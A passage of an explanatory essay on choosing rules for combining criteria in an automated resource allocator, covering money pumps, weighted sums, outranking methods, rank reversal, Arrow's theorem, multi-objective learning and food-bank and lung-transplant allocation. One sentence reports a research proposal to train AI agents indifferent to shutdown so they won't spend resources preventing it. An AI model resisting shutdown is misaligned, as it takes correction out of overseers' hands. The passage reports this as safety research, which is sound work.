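This happens in the town if the council accepts every rate from 3 to 4. Up to 100 tonnes, each extra tonne of food means 2 fewer visits. That is below every rate in the range, so the allocator can reject every plan with less than 100 tonnes. From 100 to 190 tonnes, each extra tonne means 3.33 fewer visits. Less food is better at a rate of 3 and more is better at a rate of 4, so no efficient plan on this stretch beats another. All of these plans are maximal, but none is optimal. If the range were 2.5 to 3 instead, the plan with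 100 tonnes and 300 visits would be optimal, although the council still couldn't rank some of the inferior plans against each other.

An allocator that has to find an optimal plan would report failure in the first case. If it then issued no instructions, the town would get no food and no clinic visits, which is worse than any of the plans it couldn't choose between. Broome similarly considers Buridan's ass irrational for starving between two equal piles of hay because it had no reason to prefer either.

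Maximising can also go wrong if a programmer defines a plan as dominated when another plan is better on some count and "not worse" on the others. For tonnes and visits, "not worse" means the same as "at least as good". The two differ when plans are hard to compare even on a single count, and Brian Hedden shows that the "not worse" rule then leads to cycles. Suppose a plan gives each of two districts either housing repairs or a school. Both come in a basic version and a slightly better one, and neither version of the school is better or worse than either version of the repairs.

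| Plan | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Better repairs | Basic repairs |
| 2 | Basic repairs | Better school |
| 3 | Better school | Basic school |
| 4 | Basic school | Better repairs |

Plan 1 beats plan 2 because it is better for the north and not worse for the south. By the same rule, plan 2 beats plan 3, plan 3 beats plan 4, and plan 4 beats plan 1, so the program would delete all four. If the rule said "at least as good" instead of "not worse", the program would keep them all.

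### Money pumps

According to a well-known argument, an agent with gaps in its ranking can lose resources through a series of choices that each look reasonable. Suppose that on Monday the allocator can choose the clinic plan or 130 tonnes of food with 200 visits. Neither is better, and it picks the clinic plan. On Tuesday a machine has broken down, and the alternative to the clinic plan is now 130 tonnes with 198 visits. Neither is better, but this time it picks the food. The town ends up with 198 visits when it could have had 200 and the same food. If someone now offers to restore the two visits in return for resources worth one visit, the allocator will accept, and the cycle, known as a money pump, can start again.

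The losses are limited as long as the clinic plan stays the same. Once the food plan is down to 180 visits, no rate from 3 to 4 puts it ahead of the clinic plan, so the allocator won't switch to it. But if the clinic plan on offer also gets a little worse each time, the losses can continue. An allocator that recalculates every night and picks afresh among the maximal plans could incur these losses as supplies change, even without a swindler.

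Some people conclude that a rational agent must have a complete ranking. One reply is that an agent that constantly switches between two options achieves neither. A musician who keeps changing to law and back won't succeed in either career, and a half-converted clinic can't treat anyone. This reply helps when switching is disruptive, but not when the allocator is only changing next week's rota.

Broome once argued that intentions offer some protection, because people who have chosen a plan usually intend to carry it out, and it is irrational to drop an intention without thinking. But someone who reconsiders may rationally change their mind, so the protection is weak. He finds a similar weakness in Chang's commitments, since people can also drift into a choice without committing themselves to anything. Wlodek Rabinowicz argues that the two choices together imply cyclic preferences, which are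 impermissible. Broome objects that cyclic preferences are usually forbidden because they lead to losses like this one, so the explanation is circular.

If "better" is merely vague, Broome can say that one of the two choices was definitely a mistake, although there may be no answer to which one. Monday's choice was right only if a tonne is worth at most 3.33 visits, and Tuesday's only if it is worth at least 3.4. No rate meets both conditions.

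A designer can use this observation without accepting Broome's theory, by making the allocator record its choices and allowing only sequences that some single rate would justify. In recent work on AI agents, the philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid the pump by following a simpler rule, which is never to choose an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. Under this rule, the allocator would refuse 198 visits on Tuesday because it turned down 200 on Monday. Thornley proposes deliberately giving some AI agents incomplete preferences, by training them to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, so that they won't spend resources on preventing shutdown.

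Either rule answers the money-pump argument, which applies only to choosing among maximal plans without a memory of earlier choices. But the town's situation can change permanently between Monday and Tuesday. If the machine can't be repaired, 200 visits are no longer available, and refusing 198 because of Monday's choice could bind the town to a decision it made almost at random. A sensible version of the rule would let the council cancel old entries in the record.

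### What the allocator should return

Martinez-Alier and colleagues describe two ways to handle conflicting criteria. One is to leave the decision entirely to the decision-maker. The other is to add restrictive assumptions, "consciously or not", until an ordinary method can solve the problem. An allocator can also return several plans, which is an option between the two.

Forcing a ranking is the simplest option. The allocator uses one rate, always has an answer, and can't be led through a series of swaps to a plan it ranks below the one it started with. Different offices that use the same rate will also make consistent decisions. But the choice of rate may affect the plan far more than the council realises. Now that the town has the hand method, any rate above 3.33 closes the clinic. That threshold is well inside the council's range, and even the midpoint, 3.5, which looks like a neutral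 compromise, is above it. Someone who reads only the final plan wouldn't know that a slightly lower rate would have kept the clinic open.

If the allocator returns several plans, people can see the disagreement. Some multi-criteria methods, called outranking methods, deliberately leave gaps in the ranking for this reason. But the town has infinitely many maximal plans, so the allocator has to select a few, and its selection can influence the result. If it shows only the two ends of the stretch, the council may think it has to choose between 300 visits and none. With thousands of goods there will be far more maximal plans, and no short list can represent them all. The list also depends on the range of rates, which someone chose. If the range had been 2.5 to 3 instead of 3 to 4, the council would have seen one plan and might have thought there was nothing to discuss.

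Leaving the choice to people is slow, and it doesn't create a ranking where there was none. The council may choose differently from week to week and lose resources just as an allocator with no record of its past choices would, so it also needs a record of the options it turned down. Someone also has to settle who decides and how, whether by a council vote or by asking every resident, because the council can be unanimous on a plan that residents disagree about.

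The choice can depend on how much is at stake. If two maximal plans differ by a few visits, the allocator can use a published rate from the range and record that it did so. If they differ by a whole clinic, it should show the council both plans, some in between, and the rates at which each is best. Until the council answers, the allocator can keep last week's plan running if it is still feasible and no other plan has since become better.

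## Choosing a rule for combining criteria

An allocator that searches through millions of plans needs a rule for comparing them, because a council can't discuss them all. Multi-criteria decision analysis, a branch of operations research, offers dozens of such rules. They differ mainly in how much compensation they allow, meaning how far a gain on one criterion, such as tonnes of food, can make up for a loss on another, such as clinic visits.

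The rules are easiest to compare in the town before anyone discovered the hand method. At that time, each extra tonne meant 2 fewer visits up to the plan (100, 300) and 6 fewer after that.

### Weighted sums

If a tonne counts as w visits, the weighted sum is wF + V. The best plan is (0, 500) when w is below 2, (100, 300) when it is between 2 and 6, and (150, 0) when it is above 6.

This rule assumes that a tonne is worth the same number of visits however much food the town already has, so enough food can make up for having no clinic at all. The chosen plan can also change abruptly when w changes by less than most councils could judge. At w = 5.9, the plan with 100 tonnes counts for 890 visits and the plan with 150 tonnes for 885, so the clinic stays open. At w = 6.1, they count for 910 and 915, so it closes.

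In the more general form that Bouyssou, in *Outranking Methods*, contrasts with other approaches, the allocator converts each quantity to a value before weighting and adding. The values can rise more and more slowly, so that the tenth tonne adds more than the hundredth. Suppose the council uses logarithms, with weight a on food:

maximise a log F + (1 − a) log V

With a = 0.3, the best plan is (75, 350). At that point, another tonne adds 0.3/75 = 0.004, and the 2 visits given up for it are worth 2 × 0.7/350, which is also 0.004. The best plan is (50, 400) with a = 0.2, (100, 300) with any a from 0.4 to 0.67, and (120, 180) with a = 0.8. The plan now changes gradually, and neither quantity ever reaches zero, because the logarithm falls without limit as a quantity approaches zero. But the council has to defend the choice of a logarithm as well as the weight. A logarithm implies that going from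 10 tonnes to 20 is worth as much as going from 50 to 100, which is hard to believe if people starve at 10.

### Priorities, floors and targets

Other rules restrict compensation or do without weights.

| Rule | Instruction to the allocator | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | Maximise food, then visits | (150, 0) |
| Floor | Provide at least 120 tonnes, then maximise visits | (120, 180) |
| Goal programming | Minimise the shortfall from 120 tonnes and 360 visits, counting a missing tonne as 3 missing visits | (100, 300) |
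| Equal shares | Maximise the smaller of F/150 and V/500 | (93.75, 312.5) |

Under strict priority, no gain on a lower-ranked criterion can make up for a loss on a higher-ranked one. The town loses 300 visits for the last 50 tonnes of food, and the plan would be the same if it lost 3,000. The rule suits a criterion that people can fully satisfy with modest resources, such as keeping sewage out of the drinking water. It suits food production less well, because there is almost always some way to produce a little more.

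A floor gives tonnage priority over visits only up to a stated quantity. If the floor is 120 tonnes, no number of visits makes up for a shortfall, and tonnes above the floor count for nothing. The council doesn't have to state a trade-off rate, but it must choose the floor, and a higher floor leaves room for fewer visits. If it also requires 200 visits, no plan is feasible and the solver returns an error.

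Goal programming, which Abraham Charnes and William Cooper developed in the 1950s, avoids that error by treating the numbers as targets that a plan may miss. The allocator minimises

w × (tonnes short of 120) + (visits short of 360)

Goal programming behaves like a weighted sum until a plan reaches a target, and then that good stops counting. If the weight w is below 2, the best plan is (70, 360), and if w is above 6, it is (120, 180), so a badly chosen weight does less damage than in an ordinary weighted sum. Targets that are too low cause a different problem. If the council asks for 80 tonnes and 250 visits, the plan (80, 250) has no shortfall, and the solver may return it even though the town could have (100, 300). A second run that maximises output among the plans with no shortfall prevents this. Cockshott's harmony formula is related to goal programming, and its small bonus for exceeding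 a target serves the same purpose.

Equal shares compares the amount of each good with the most the town could make of it. At 93.75 tonnes of food and 312.5 clinic visits, the town gets 62.5% of both maximums and runs out of labour. Samothrakis's humanity score works the same way, but with promised quantities in place of maximums. Nobody has to state a weight, and the result looks fair, but it depends on extreme plans that the town would never choose. Suppose the power station offers another 90 MWh a week. The town could then grow 165 tonnes if it produced only food, and equal shares would give 99.4 tonnes and 301 visits. The clinic would lose 11 visits because of the extra electricity, even though the new plan needs only 898 MWh, which the town already had.

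### ELECTRE

In the late 1960s, according to Bouyssou, French analysts grew dissatisfied with value functions in practical work, and Bernard Roy developed a family of methods called ELECTRE. These are outranking methods, which compare plans in pairs. One plan outranks another if it is at least as good on a large enough majority of the criteria and not far worse on any of them. In the oldest version, ELECTRE I, the criteria have weights that add up to 1, and

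c(x, y) = total weight of the criteria on which x is at least as good as y

Plan x outranks plan y if c(x, y) reaches a required majority s and y's lead on each remaining criterion is below that criterion's veto threshold.

With two equally weighted criteria, the method can't separate efficient plans, because each is better on one. Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010), in *Electre Methods*, consider it best suited to problems with more than five criteria, up to twelve or thirteen. Three are enough to show how it works. Suppose the town also repairs houses and is considering these plans:

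| Plan | Tonnes of food | Clinic visits | House repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 150 | 20 |
| B | 90 | 250 | 10 |
| C | 80 | 200 | 30 |

If each criterion has a weight of one third and the required majority is 0.6, a plan outranks another when it is better on two criteria. A outranks B on food and repairs, B outranks C on food and visits, and C outranks A on visits and repairs. The comparisons form a cycle, so no plan wins. If the council raises the required majority to 0.7, no plan outranks any other, so there is still no winner.

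Now suppose the council keeps the majority at 0.6 but adds a veto that stops a plan from outranking another if it is more than 80 visits behind. A is 100 visits behind B, so it no longer outranks B, which breaks the cycle. ELECTRE I then produces a shortlist, called the kernel, in which no plan outranks another and every plan left out is outranked by one on the list. Here the kernel is A and B. C is left out because B outranks it, and A stays because only C outranks it. A council might wonder why A is on the shortlist when C outranks it and is not.

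The case for ELECTRE rests on examples like this one, which Figueira and colleagues use to criticise the weighted sum. Two options have scores out of 10 on four equally weighted criteria.

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 8.125 |
| Y | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 8.100 |

X has the higher average because three small leads make up for one large deficit. If Y's score on criterion 3 rises from 7.3 to 7.5, Y overtakes X, although a difference that small may be measurement error.

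Later versions of ELECTRE use thresholds to deal with this. In the example, a lead of up to 1 point counts as no difference, a lead of 2 points or more counts fully, and a lead in between counts in part. The statement that Y is at least as good as X gets full support from criteria 3 and 4, and 80% support from criteria 1 and 2, where X leads by 1.2 points. The total is 0.9, though an addition error in the paper makes it 0.8. The statement that X is at least as good as Y gets 0.75. With a required majority of 0.8, Y outranks X, X doesn't outrank Y, and the extra 0.2 points on criterion 3 make no difference. A veto threshold of 3 points would also stop X from outranking Y, whatever the required majority, because X is 3.1 points behind on criterion 4.

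This criticism of the weighted sum is fair when the data are poor, as they often are in physical accounts. It matters less when the criteria are quantities that clerks have counted carefully, such as tonnes and visits. Figueira and colleagues accept that other methods are usually better when every criterion is quantitative, unless people want to limit compensation or don't trust the data.

For an allocator, the more serious limitation is that ELECTRE doesn't score plans, so a solver can't use it to search for better ones and it yields no shadow prices. It also needs a finite list of plans to compare in pairs, and a list of 1,000 plans has 499,500 pairs. It fits best at the end, when a solver has found some efficient plans and a council wants to discuss them.

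### PROMETHEE

PROMETHEE, which Jean-Pierre Brans and Bertrand Mareschal developed, also compares plans in pairs but can produce a complete ranking. On each criterion, a preference function turns plan a's lead over plan b into a number from 0 to 1. Multiplying these numbers by the criteria's weights and adding them up gives π(a, b), the strength of the case for a over b. A plan's net flow is then

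φ(a) = the average, over all other plans b, of π(a, b) − π(b, a)

PROMETHEE II chooses the plan with the highest net flow. PROMETHEE I keeps the cases for and against each plan separate and, as *The SMAA-PROMETHEE methods* (2013) explains, leaves some pairs of plans unranked.

The preference functions matter as much as the weights. In the town, suppose food and visits each have a weight of one half. On each criterion, one option's lead over another has no effect up to the lower threshold and full effect at or above the upper threshold. Between the two, the strength of preference rises linearly.

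| Food thresholds (tonnes) | Visit thresholds | (0, 500) | (100, 300) | (150, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 150 | 0 and 500 | −0.07 | 0.13 | −0.07 |
| 0 and 50 | 300 and 500 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 100 and 150 | 0 and 200 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

Any of the three plans can come first without a change in the weights. If a council decided that food and health were equally important but left the thresholds to a technician, the technician's choices could determine which plan came first. In *From Outranking Flow Scores to Linear Programs*, Flachs and De Smet (2026) also found that every option in an existing dataset could be ranked first at the original weights. They allowed any preference function that never falls as the lead grows, which is more freedom than most analysts would use. Still, they conclude, convincingly, that people can't sensibly set weights and preference functions independently.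 They propose specifying how much weighted preference each step up in a lead adds, which sets both at once.

*Note on the PROMETHEE net flow computation* (Mareschal, 2015) shows that PROMETHEE II gives the same ranking as a weighted sum if the preference functions are straight lines wide enough to cover every difference. It also shows that if any lead, however small, counts fully, the ranking matches that of a Borda count, in which each criterion awards points according to rank. Under the Borda count, the town's three corner plans all tie, because a plan that ranks high on food ranks equally low on visits.

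### Rank reversal

Analysts often scale criteria such as tonnes and visits to numbers between 0 and 1 before adding them, commonly by dividing each value by the best one on the list for that criterion. Suppose the council does this with equal weights, and somebody then adds an old proposal for 1,000 visits and no food. The proposal would need 2,000 hours of labour, twice what the town has, but it stays on the list.

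| Plan | Score among three plans | Score among four plans |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 500) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| (100, 300) | 1.27 | 0.97 |
| (150, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0, 1,000) | not listed | 1.00 |

The plan (100, 300) beats (150, 0) before the addition but loses to it afterwards, although neither plan has changed. If the council rules out the impossible proposal only after reading the scores, it will close its clinic.

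This is called rank reversal, and it happens here because each criterion is divided by its best value. Dividing food by 150 and visits by 500 makes a tonne of food count as 500/150, or 3.3 visits. The new row raises the best value for visits to 1,000, so a tonne counts as 6.7 visits, even though no one decided to change the trade-off rate. This new rate is above the 6 visits per tonne at which the weighted sum switches to all food.

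An option can have this effect even if it is worse than every other. *PEJWAK* (2026) describes a test in which the added option was worse than all the originals on all five criteria, so it could change their order only by stretching the range used for scaling. The paper proves that its scores don't depend on which options are listed if analysts fix the range in advance. In the town, fixing the range means fixing the trade-off rate, so the council might as well discuss the rate openly.

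In 1983, Valerie Belton and Tony Gear drew attention to the problem in the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a popular method in which people compare options in pairs. They found that adding a dominated option, or a near copy of an existing one, could reorder the rest. Thomas Saaty, who invented the AHP, and Luis Vargas replied that such a reversal may be legitimate. According to *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025), their reason was that a new option can change the context of the decision. That is sometimes true. If the council learns that a similar town provides 1,000 visits with the same staff, it may rightly become dissatisfied with 300. But the council can then revise its weights because it has learned something about clinics, whereas the spreadsheet would reverse the ranking even if the 1,000 were a typing error.

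Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025), in *Closing a 17-Year Gap*, checked how common such inconsistencies are. They reproduced 27 worked examples of 20 published methods, mostly examples that the inventors had chosen to show off their methods, and ran three tests. In 26 of the 27, the winner stayed first when they made a losing option slightly worse. When they compared the options two at a time, four examples produced cycles. When they rebuilt the full ranking from those pairs, only 14 examples matched the original. They attributed most of the additional failures to methods that calculate their scaling from all the options present, as the town's spreadsheet does.

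Figueira and colleagues defend outranking methods by arguing that a rank reversal shows the comparison between two options was never robust, and that the analysis is meant to help people think, not to reveal a true ranking that already exists. Dejaegere and De Smet (2022) support part of this argument for PROMETHEE, where reversals can happen only between options with similar net flows. They also tighten the bound on how similar the flows must be. An analyst can report those options as too close to rank. This defence is reasonable when people read the results and argue about them, but weaker when an allocator carries out the top plan overnight. A weighted sum with fixed weights and fixed units doesn't produce rank reversals.

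### What a weight means

Suppose residents tell the council that food is twice as important as clinic visits. The council can turn this into a rule in several ways.

| Rule | How it uses "twice as important" | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of tonnes and visits | A tonne counts as 2 visits | Everything from (0, 500) to (100, 300) ties |
| Weighted sum of shares of the maximum | A tonne counts as 6.7 visits | (150, 0) |
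| Weighted logarithms | Food has two-thirds of the weight | (100, 300) |
| ELECTRE with a majority of 0.6 and no veto | Food has two votes out of three | (150, 0) |

In a weighted sum, a weight is a trade-off rate, so it depends on the units. If the farm starts reporting in kilograms instead of tonnes, the weight on food has to fall by a factor of 1,000, or the allocator will value a tonne at 2,000 visits. If analysts scale the quantities first, the weight is the value of one criterion's whole range relative to another's, here 150 tonnes relative to 500 visits. Residents who call food more important may be thinking of food in general, including the first tonnes that keep people alive, rather than this 150-tonne range.

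In ELECTRE a weight is a number of votes, and Bouyssou warns against reading it as a trade-off rate. Switching from tonnes to kilograms doesn't change it. Small changes to the weights often don't change the result, which depends only on which groups of criteria reach the required majority. In the example with house repairs, weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 would give the same result as equal weights, since any two criteria still add up to at least 0.6. But votes don't depend on the size of a lead, so unless a veto applies, a lead of 1 tonne earns food as many votes as a lead of 100 tonnes.

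A survey that asks only how important each criterion is can't supply the weights for a weighted sum. The specifier has to choose the rule first and then ask a question that fits it, such as how many visits residents would give up for one more tonne.

### Criteria as voters

A council that doesn't trust any exchange rate might try to use only rankings. Each criterion would rank the plans, and some voting rule would combine the rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this has severe limits. His theorem is about voters, but Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply it to criteria. With three or more options, no rule can always produce a complete and consistent ranking while meeting all of these conditions:

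- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If one option is better than another on every criterion, it ranks higher overall.
- The order of two options depends only on how each criterion ranks those two.
- No single criterion always decides the result.

Each of the rules above has a different weakness. Strict priority makes food the deciding criterion. Majority voting can produce cycles, as it did with house repairs. A Borda count never produces cycles, but the presence of a third option can change the order of the other two.

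Gordienko and colleagues found both problems in a standard test of AI systems, which covers 57 school and university subjects. When they ranked 23 language models by majority across measures of accuracy and efficiency, cycles appeared in 51 subjects. When they instead averaged ranks on accuracy, speed and length of answer, adding one model reversed the order of others in 44 subjects.

Such failures are less common when the rankings are single-peaked, meaning that people can arrange the options in a line so that each criterion has one best point and gets steadily worse on either side of it. With an odd number of criteria, majority voting then gives a consistent ranking. The town's efficient plans form such a line, from all clinic to all food, with visits best at one end and food at the other. Suppose last week's plan was (100, 300), and the council adds a third criterion, which is to have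 as few workers as possible change jobs. Last week's plan then beats every other by two criteria to one. The ranking is consistent, but the third criterion determines the winner because its best point lies between the other two, and that point is whatever the town did last week.

Majority voting across criteria is more likely to be consistent when the criteria measure similar things, which is also when a rule for combining them is least needed. Gordienko and colleagues report that it was consistent in every case when all three criteria measured accuracy, but in only 81% of cases when one measured accuracy and two measured efficiency. An allocator's situation is closer to the second, because it compares only efficient plans, and among these a plan that does better on one criterion must do worse on another.

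Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, so it doesn't show that no good objective exists. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) comes close to that conclusion when it argues that consistently combining incommensurable criteria necessarily leads to intransitive preferences. But the town knows quantities as well as rankings, and *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) notes that using more than rankings makes positive results possible. Maximising 4F + V ranks all plans consistently, lets both goods count, and compares any two plans without looking at a third. It avoids Arrow's result because it uses the size of the difference between plans, such as 50 tonnes, as well as which plan has more. The theorem shows that a planner needs more information than rankings to choose a plan, and a trade-off rate is one way to supply it.

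### Keeping a set of efficient plans

Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when they train a system for several goals. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the system receives a separate reward for each goal and learns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. *TREX* (2026) distinguishes methods that learn one policy, usually by combining the rewards into a single number, from methods that learn a set of policies with different trade-offs and let people choose among them later.

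The main reason to learn a set of efficient plans is that the desired trade-off may change. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a walking robot that should move fast when energy is plentiful and carefully when it is scarce. A town might similarly want more clinic visits during an epidemic. If the allocator already has the set, it can switch plans without a new search.

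One way to build the set is to run a weighted sum many times with different weights, but *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025) calls an exhaustive search of this kind impractical. Ten goals with weights in steps of 10% give 92,378 combinations, and each needs its own training run. Its method instead looks for directions in which a policy can improve on all goals together. In the town, each run takes almost no time, but changing the weights would still mostly return the three corner plans and skip everything between them. Raising a floor on food from 0 to 150 tonnes in small steps would cover the whole frontier.

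AI agents can also keep several candidates while they work. In *MOAE*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) had agents plan trips and scored each attempt on how well it met the traveller's constraints, how soundly the agent used its tools, and how much untrusted text influenced it. The agent made one attempt and then two rounds of three more, each aimed at improving one of the scores. It kept every attempt that no other attempt dominated. A rule picked the answer only at the end, by discarding attempts that were worse than the first on the task or on safety and then applying a strict order of priority to the rest.

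With the language model Gemma, this raised the task score from 0.75 for a single attempt to 0.84. A search guided by an equally weighted sum reached 0.79 with the same number of attempts and almost the same safety risk. The set also contained much more extreme choices. Always picking the safest attempt would have cut the risk score from 0.21 to 0.06, but lowered the task score to 0.65. Jiang and colleagues compared their method with only one set of weights, and they say the comparison doesn't show that their method would beat every other set.

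Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, got good results by combining criteria into a single number. They had an AI agent rewrite the program code around a language model to improve accuracy, safety and cost. The reward explicitly counted a saving of 1,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes, as equal to one percentage point of accuracy. They compared this joint search with a staged search that improved accuracy first and then cut tokens while holding accuracy roughly fixed. The joint search scored 0.611 on accuracy against 0.584 and used 95 fewer tokens per example. Because it did better on both measures, its advantage doesn't depend on the trade-off rate they chose. They attribute the difference to the staged search having fixed the program's structure before cost was taken into account.

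The two results are compatible, because both searches did better when they didn't commit early to one goal or one fixed compromise. Mukherjee and Tanjim's agent ranked its programs by a single number, but it also had the separate scores, so it could work out which ones a change had affected. An allocator could likewise search with a weighted sum while recording the tonnes and visits for every efficient plan it finds.

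The allocator would still need a rule for choosing among the efficient plans it has kept, and that rule can greatly affect the outcome. Suppose the town uses the rule from Jiang and colleagues, requiring at least as much of both goods as last week and then maximising food. If last week's plan wastefully provided 90 tonnes of food and 290 visits, the new plan provides about 102 tonnes and 290 visits, which is clearly better. But if last week's plan provided no food and 500 visits, the town will go without food again, because every other plan has fewer visits, however many efficient plans the allocator has kept.

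## Finding the trade-offs: bids, surveys, votes and learned preferences

Somebody has to supply the numbers for whichever rule the town's council adopts to combine food and clinic visits. The council could give residents a limited artificial budget and watch how they spend it, survey them, let elected boards choose among whole plans, or train a model on choices people have already made. An American food charity has used artificial budgets to allocate food since 2005, and US transplant officials have used a survey to help decide who gets a lung, so there is some evidence of how budgets and surveys work when people depend on the results.

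### Bidding for donated food

Feeding America passes donated food to about 210 regional food banks, which supply local pantries and soup kitchens. It doesn't sell the food, so it has no money prices to guide it. In *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017), the economist Canice Prendergast describes how the charity changed its allocation system in 2005. He helped design the new system.

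The old system was designed to give food banks equal pounds of food per client. Food banks waited in a queue, ordered by how much food they had received relative to their Goal Factor, Feeding America's measure of local poverty. The food bank at the head of the queue had four to six hours to accept a truckload, and any food it refused counted as food received. The system met its goal almost perfectly, since a 1% higher Goal Factor went with 1.01% more pounds. But a pound of potatoes counted the same as a pound of cereal, and Feeding America offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. Feeding America couldn't easily prevent such mistakes because it supplied only about a quarter of the food its members handled and knew little about the rest.

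Food banks now bid for truckloads with an artificial currency called shares:

1. Feeding America gave each food bank a starting balance in proportion to its Goal Factor.
2. Each weekday it lists the available loads, about 50 a day when Prendergast wrote, and food banks submit sealed bids at noon and 4 p.m. The highest bidder pays what it bid.
3. At midnight Feeding America hands the day's spent shares back out, again in proportion to Goal Factor.

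Food banks can't buy shares with money, so wealthy donors give a food bank in a rich city no advantage. Smaller food banks can borrow shares or bid jointly for part of a truckload. A food bank that wants compensation for hauling away something undesirable can bid a negative number of shares, down to −2,000. John Arnold, who ran a food bank in Michigan and sat on the design committee, told Prendergast at the start that he was a socialist and didn't believe in markets, but he became one of the system's most enthusiastic users.

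From 2005 to 2011, a pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Prendergast also divided all the goods into a more expensive group and a cheaper group, and a pound from the first cost almost as much as 7 pounds from the second.

The price ratio is a trade-off rate for the next pound of food, given what is already in the warehouses. Food banks already received so much produce from local donors that more of it was worth almost nothing to them, so neither ratio means that hungry people would swap 49 pounds of vegetables for a pound of cereal. An allocator that used 49 as a fixed weight in a weighted sum would keep favouring cereal at that rate even after the warehouses had filled with it.

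Under the new system, food banks with good local supplies bought small amounts of expensive food and left some of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for the others. Food banks that concentrated on cheap food got 66% more of it than under the old system, and 10% more of the expensive food. Pounds per client became very unequal, which was a very bad result by the old objective. Over five years, a quarter of food banks received less than half as many pounds as before, and another quarter received twice as many.

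Sam Altmann's *Choice by Design* estimates whether food banks were better off bidding in auctions than waiting in the old queue. Altmann had records of the bids, including losing ones, that 165 food banks made in 26,617 auctions between 2014 and 2017. He couldn't see the food banks' stocks, so he inferred them from the bidding. For instance, after a food bank wins a load of one type of food, it is about 35% less likely to bid on that type over the next few days. He then simulated how the same food banks would have fared in the queue.

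Altmann found that welfare was 32.7% higher under the new system, and that on average 87.9% of food banks were better off. He measures welfare in shares and converts it into tons of food, with zero meaning that Feeding America distributes nothing. The old system scores 215 tons a day and the new one 320, which was the actual daily supply. The 32.7% is the gain, about 105 tons, divided by that supply. These figures give more weight to food banks with higher Goal Factors. Without that weighting, the gain is 27%.

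Altmann also changed the old system one step at a time to see where the gain came from.

| Change | Gain in tons a day | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Offer each load to every food bank, instead of to about ten | 17 | 16% |
| Let food banks bid for each load as it arrives | 38 | 36% |
| Auction the day's loads together | 50 | 48% |

Bidding, which lets food banks signal how strongly they want a load, accounts for only 36% of the gain. Auctioning in batches accounts for more, because a food bank that can see all the day's food can avoid filling its last shelf with crackers just before pasta arrives. A planner could show people the whole day's supply without a currency. But Altmann added batching to a system that already had bids and couldn't simulate it without them, so batching might help less on its own. His error ranges are also wide, at 4 to 66 tons for bidding and 16 to 83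 for batching.

In another simulation, food banks had to accept randomly assigned food unless they had no room for it. Welfare fell below zero, meaning the food banks would have been better off with no deliveries, because unwanted food still takes up trucks, shelves and volunteers' time. Yet every one of those deliveries would have raised the score of an allocator that maximised pounds delivered.

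The trade-off rate that Feeding America gets from its auction depends on how many shares it gives each food bank. Suppose two food banks bid on 100 pounds of cereal and 100 pounds of produce. The northern one always spends 80% of its shares on cereal, the southern one spends 40%, and both spend the rest on produce. If each has 100 shares, they spend 120 on cereal and 80 on produce, so a pound of cereal is worth 1.5 pounds of produce. If the north has 150 shares and the south has 50, they spend 140 and 60, and a pound of cereal is worth about 2.3 pounds of produce, even though the food and everyone's tastes are the same. The Goal Factor formula, which sets the shares, is therefore part of the objective, and Feeding America can't tell from the bids whether it is fair.

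Prendergast thinks the system works partly because over a million pounds of food arrive every day and food banks expect to keep bidding for years. A food bank that loses an auction can save its shares and try again the next day. The same approach could fail for lung transplants because a patient may not live long enough to try again.

### Asking people what matters

In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for who is offered a donated organ. Its lung policy used to apply hard boundaries on factors such as distance from the donor hospital. In 2019 UNOS, the non-profit organisation that ran the network, decided to replace them with a single score for each candidate, a weighted sum of points for several attributes. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (2024) gives an example in which a child near the donor hospital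 ranks ahead of a patient who is probably in more urgent need. More weight on urgency, or less on age and distance, could reverse the order.

UNOS first used data from thousands of past rankings to estimate the weights implicit in the existing policy. It then asked people what the weights should be, using the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), in which people compare criteria two at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose a resident of the town says that food is 2 times as important as clinic visits, visits are 3 times as important as house repairs, and food is 4 times as important as repairs.

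| | Food | Visits | Repairs | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 56% |
| Visits | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 32% |
| Repairs | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 12% |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three numbers in a row, and dividing it by the column's total gives the weight. (Thomas Saaty's original method uses the table's principal eigenvector, which gives the same weights when there are three criteria.) The resident's answers are slightly inconsistent, because two of them imply that the third should be 2 × 3 = 6, but it was 4. The AHP spreads this discrepancy over the weights, and analysts can calculate how inconsistent the answers were.

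In August 2020, OPTN's *Request for Feedback* invited the transplant community to compare six attributes in this way: medical urgency, survival after the transplant, biology that makes a candidate hard to match, being under 18, having been a living donor, and placement efficiency, which covers the distance and cost of getting the organ to the patient. The lung committee did the exercise too. OPTN's *Lung Transplantation Committee Meeting Summary* (2020) for 15 October gives some of the resulting weights, and the summary for 21 October converts them into exchange rates in nautical miles.

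| | Existing policy | Committee | Community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on placement efficiency | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| Weight on being under 18 | 4% | 26% | 22% |
| Miles that offset one day less of expected survival on the waiting list | 1.2 | 47 | 27.2 |
| Miles that offset one day more of expected survival after the transplant | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.5 |

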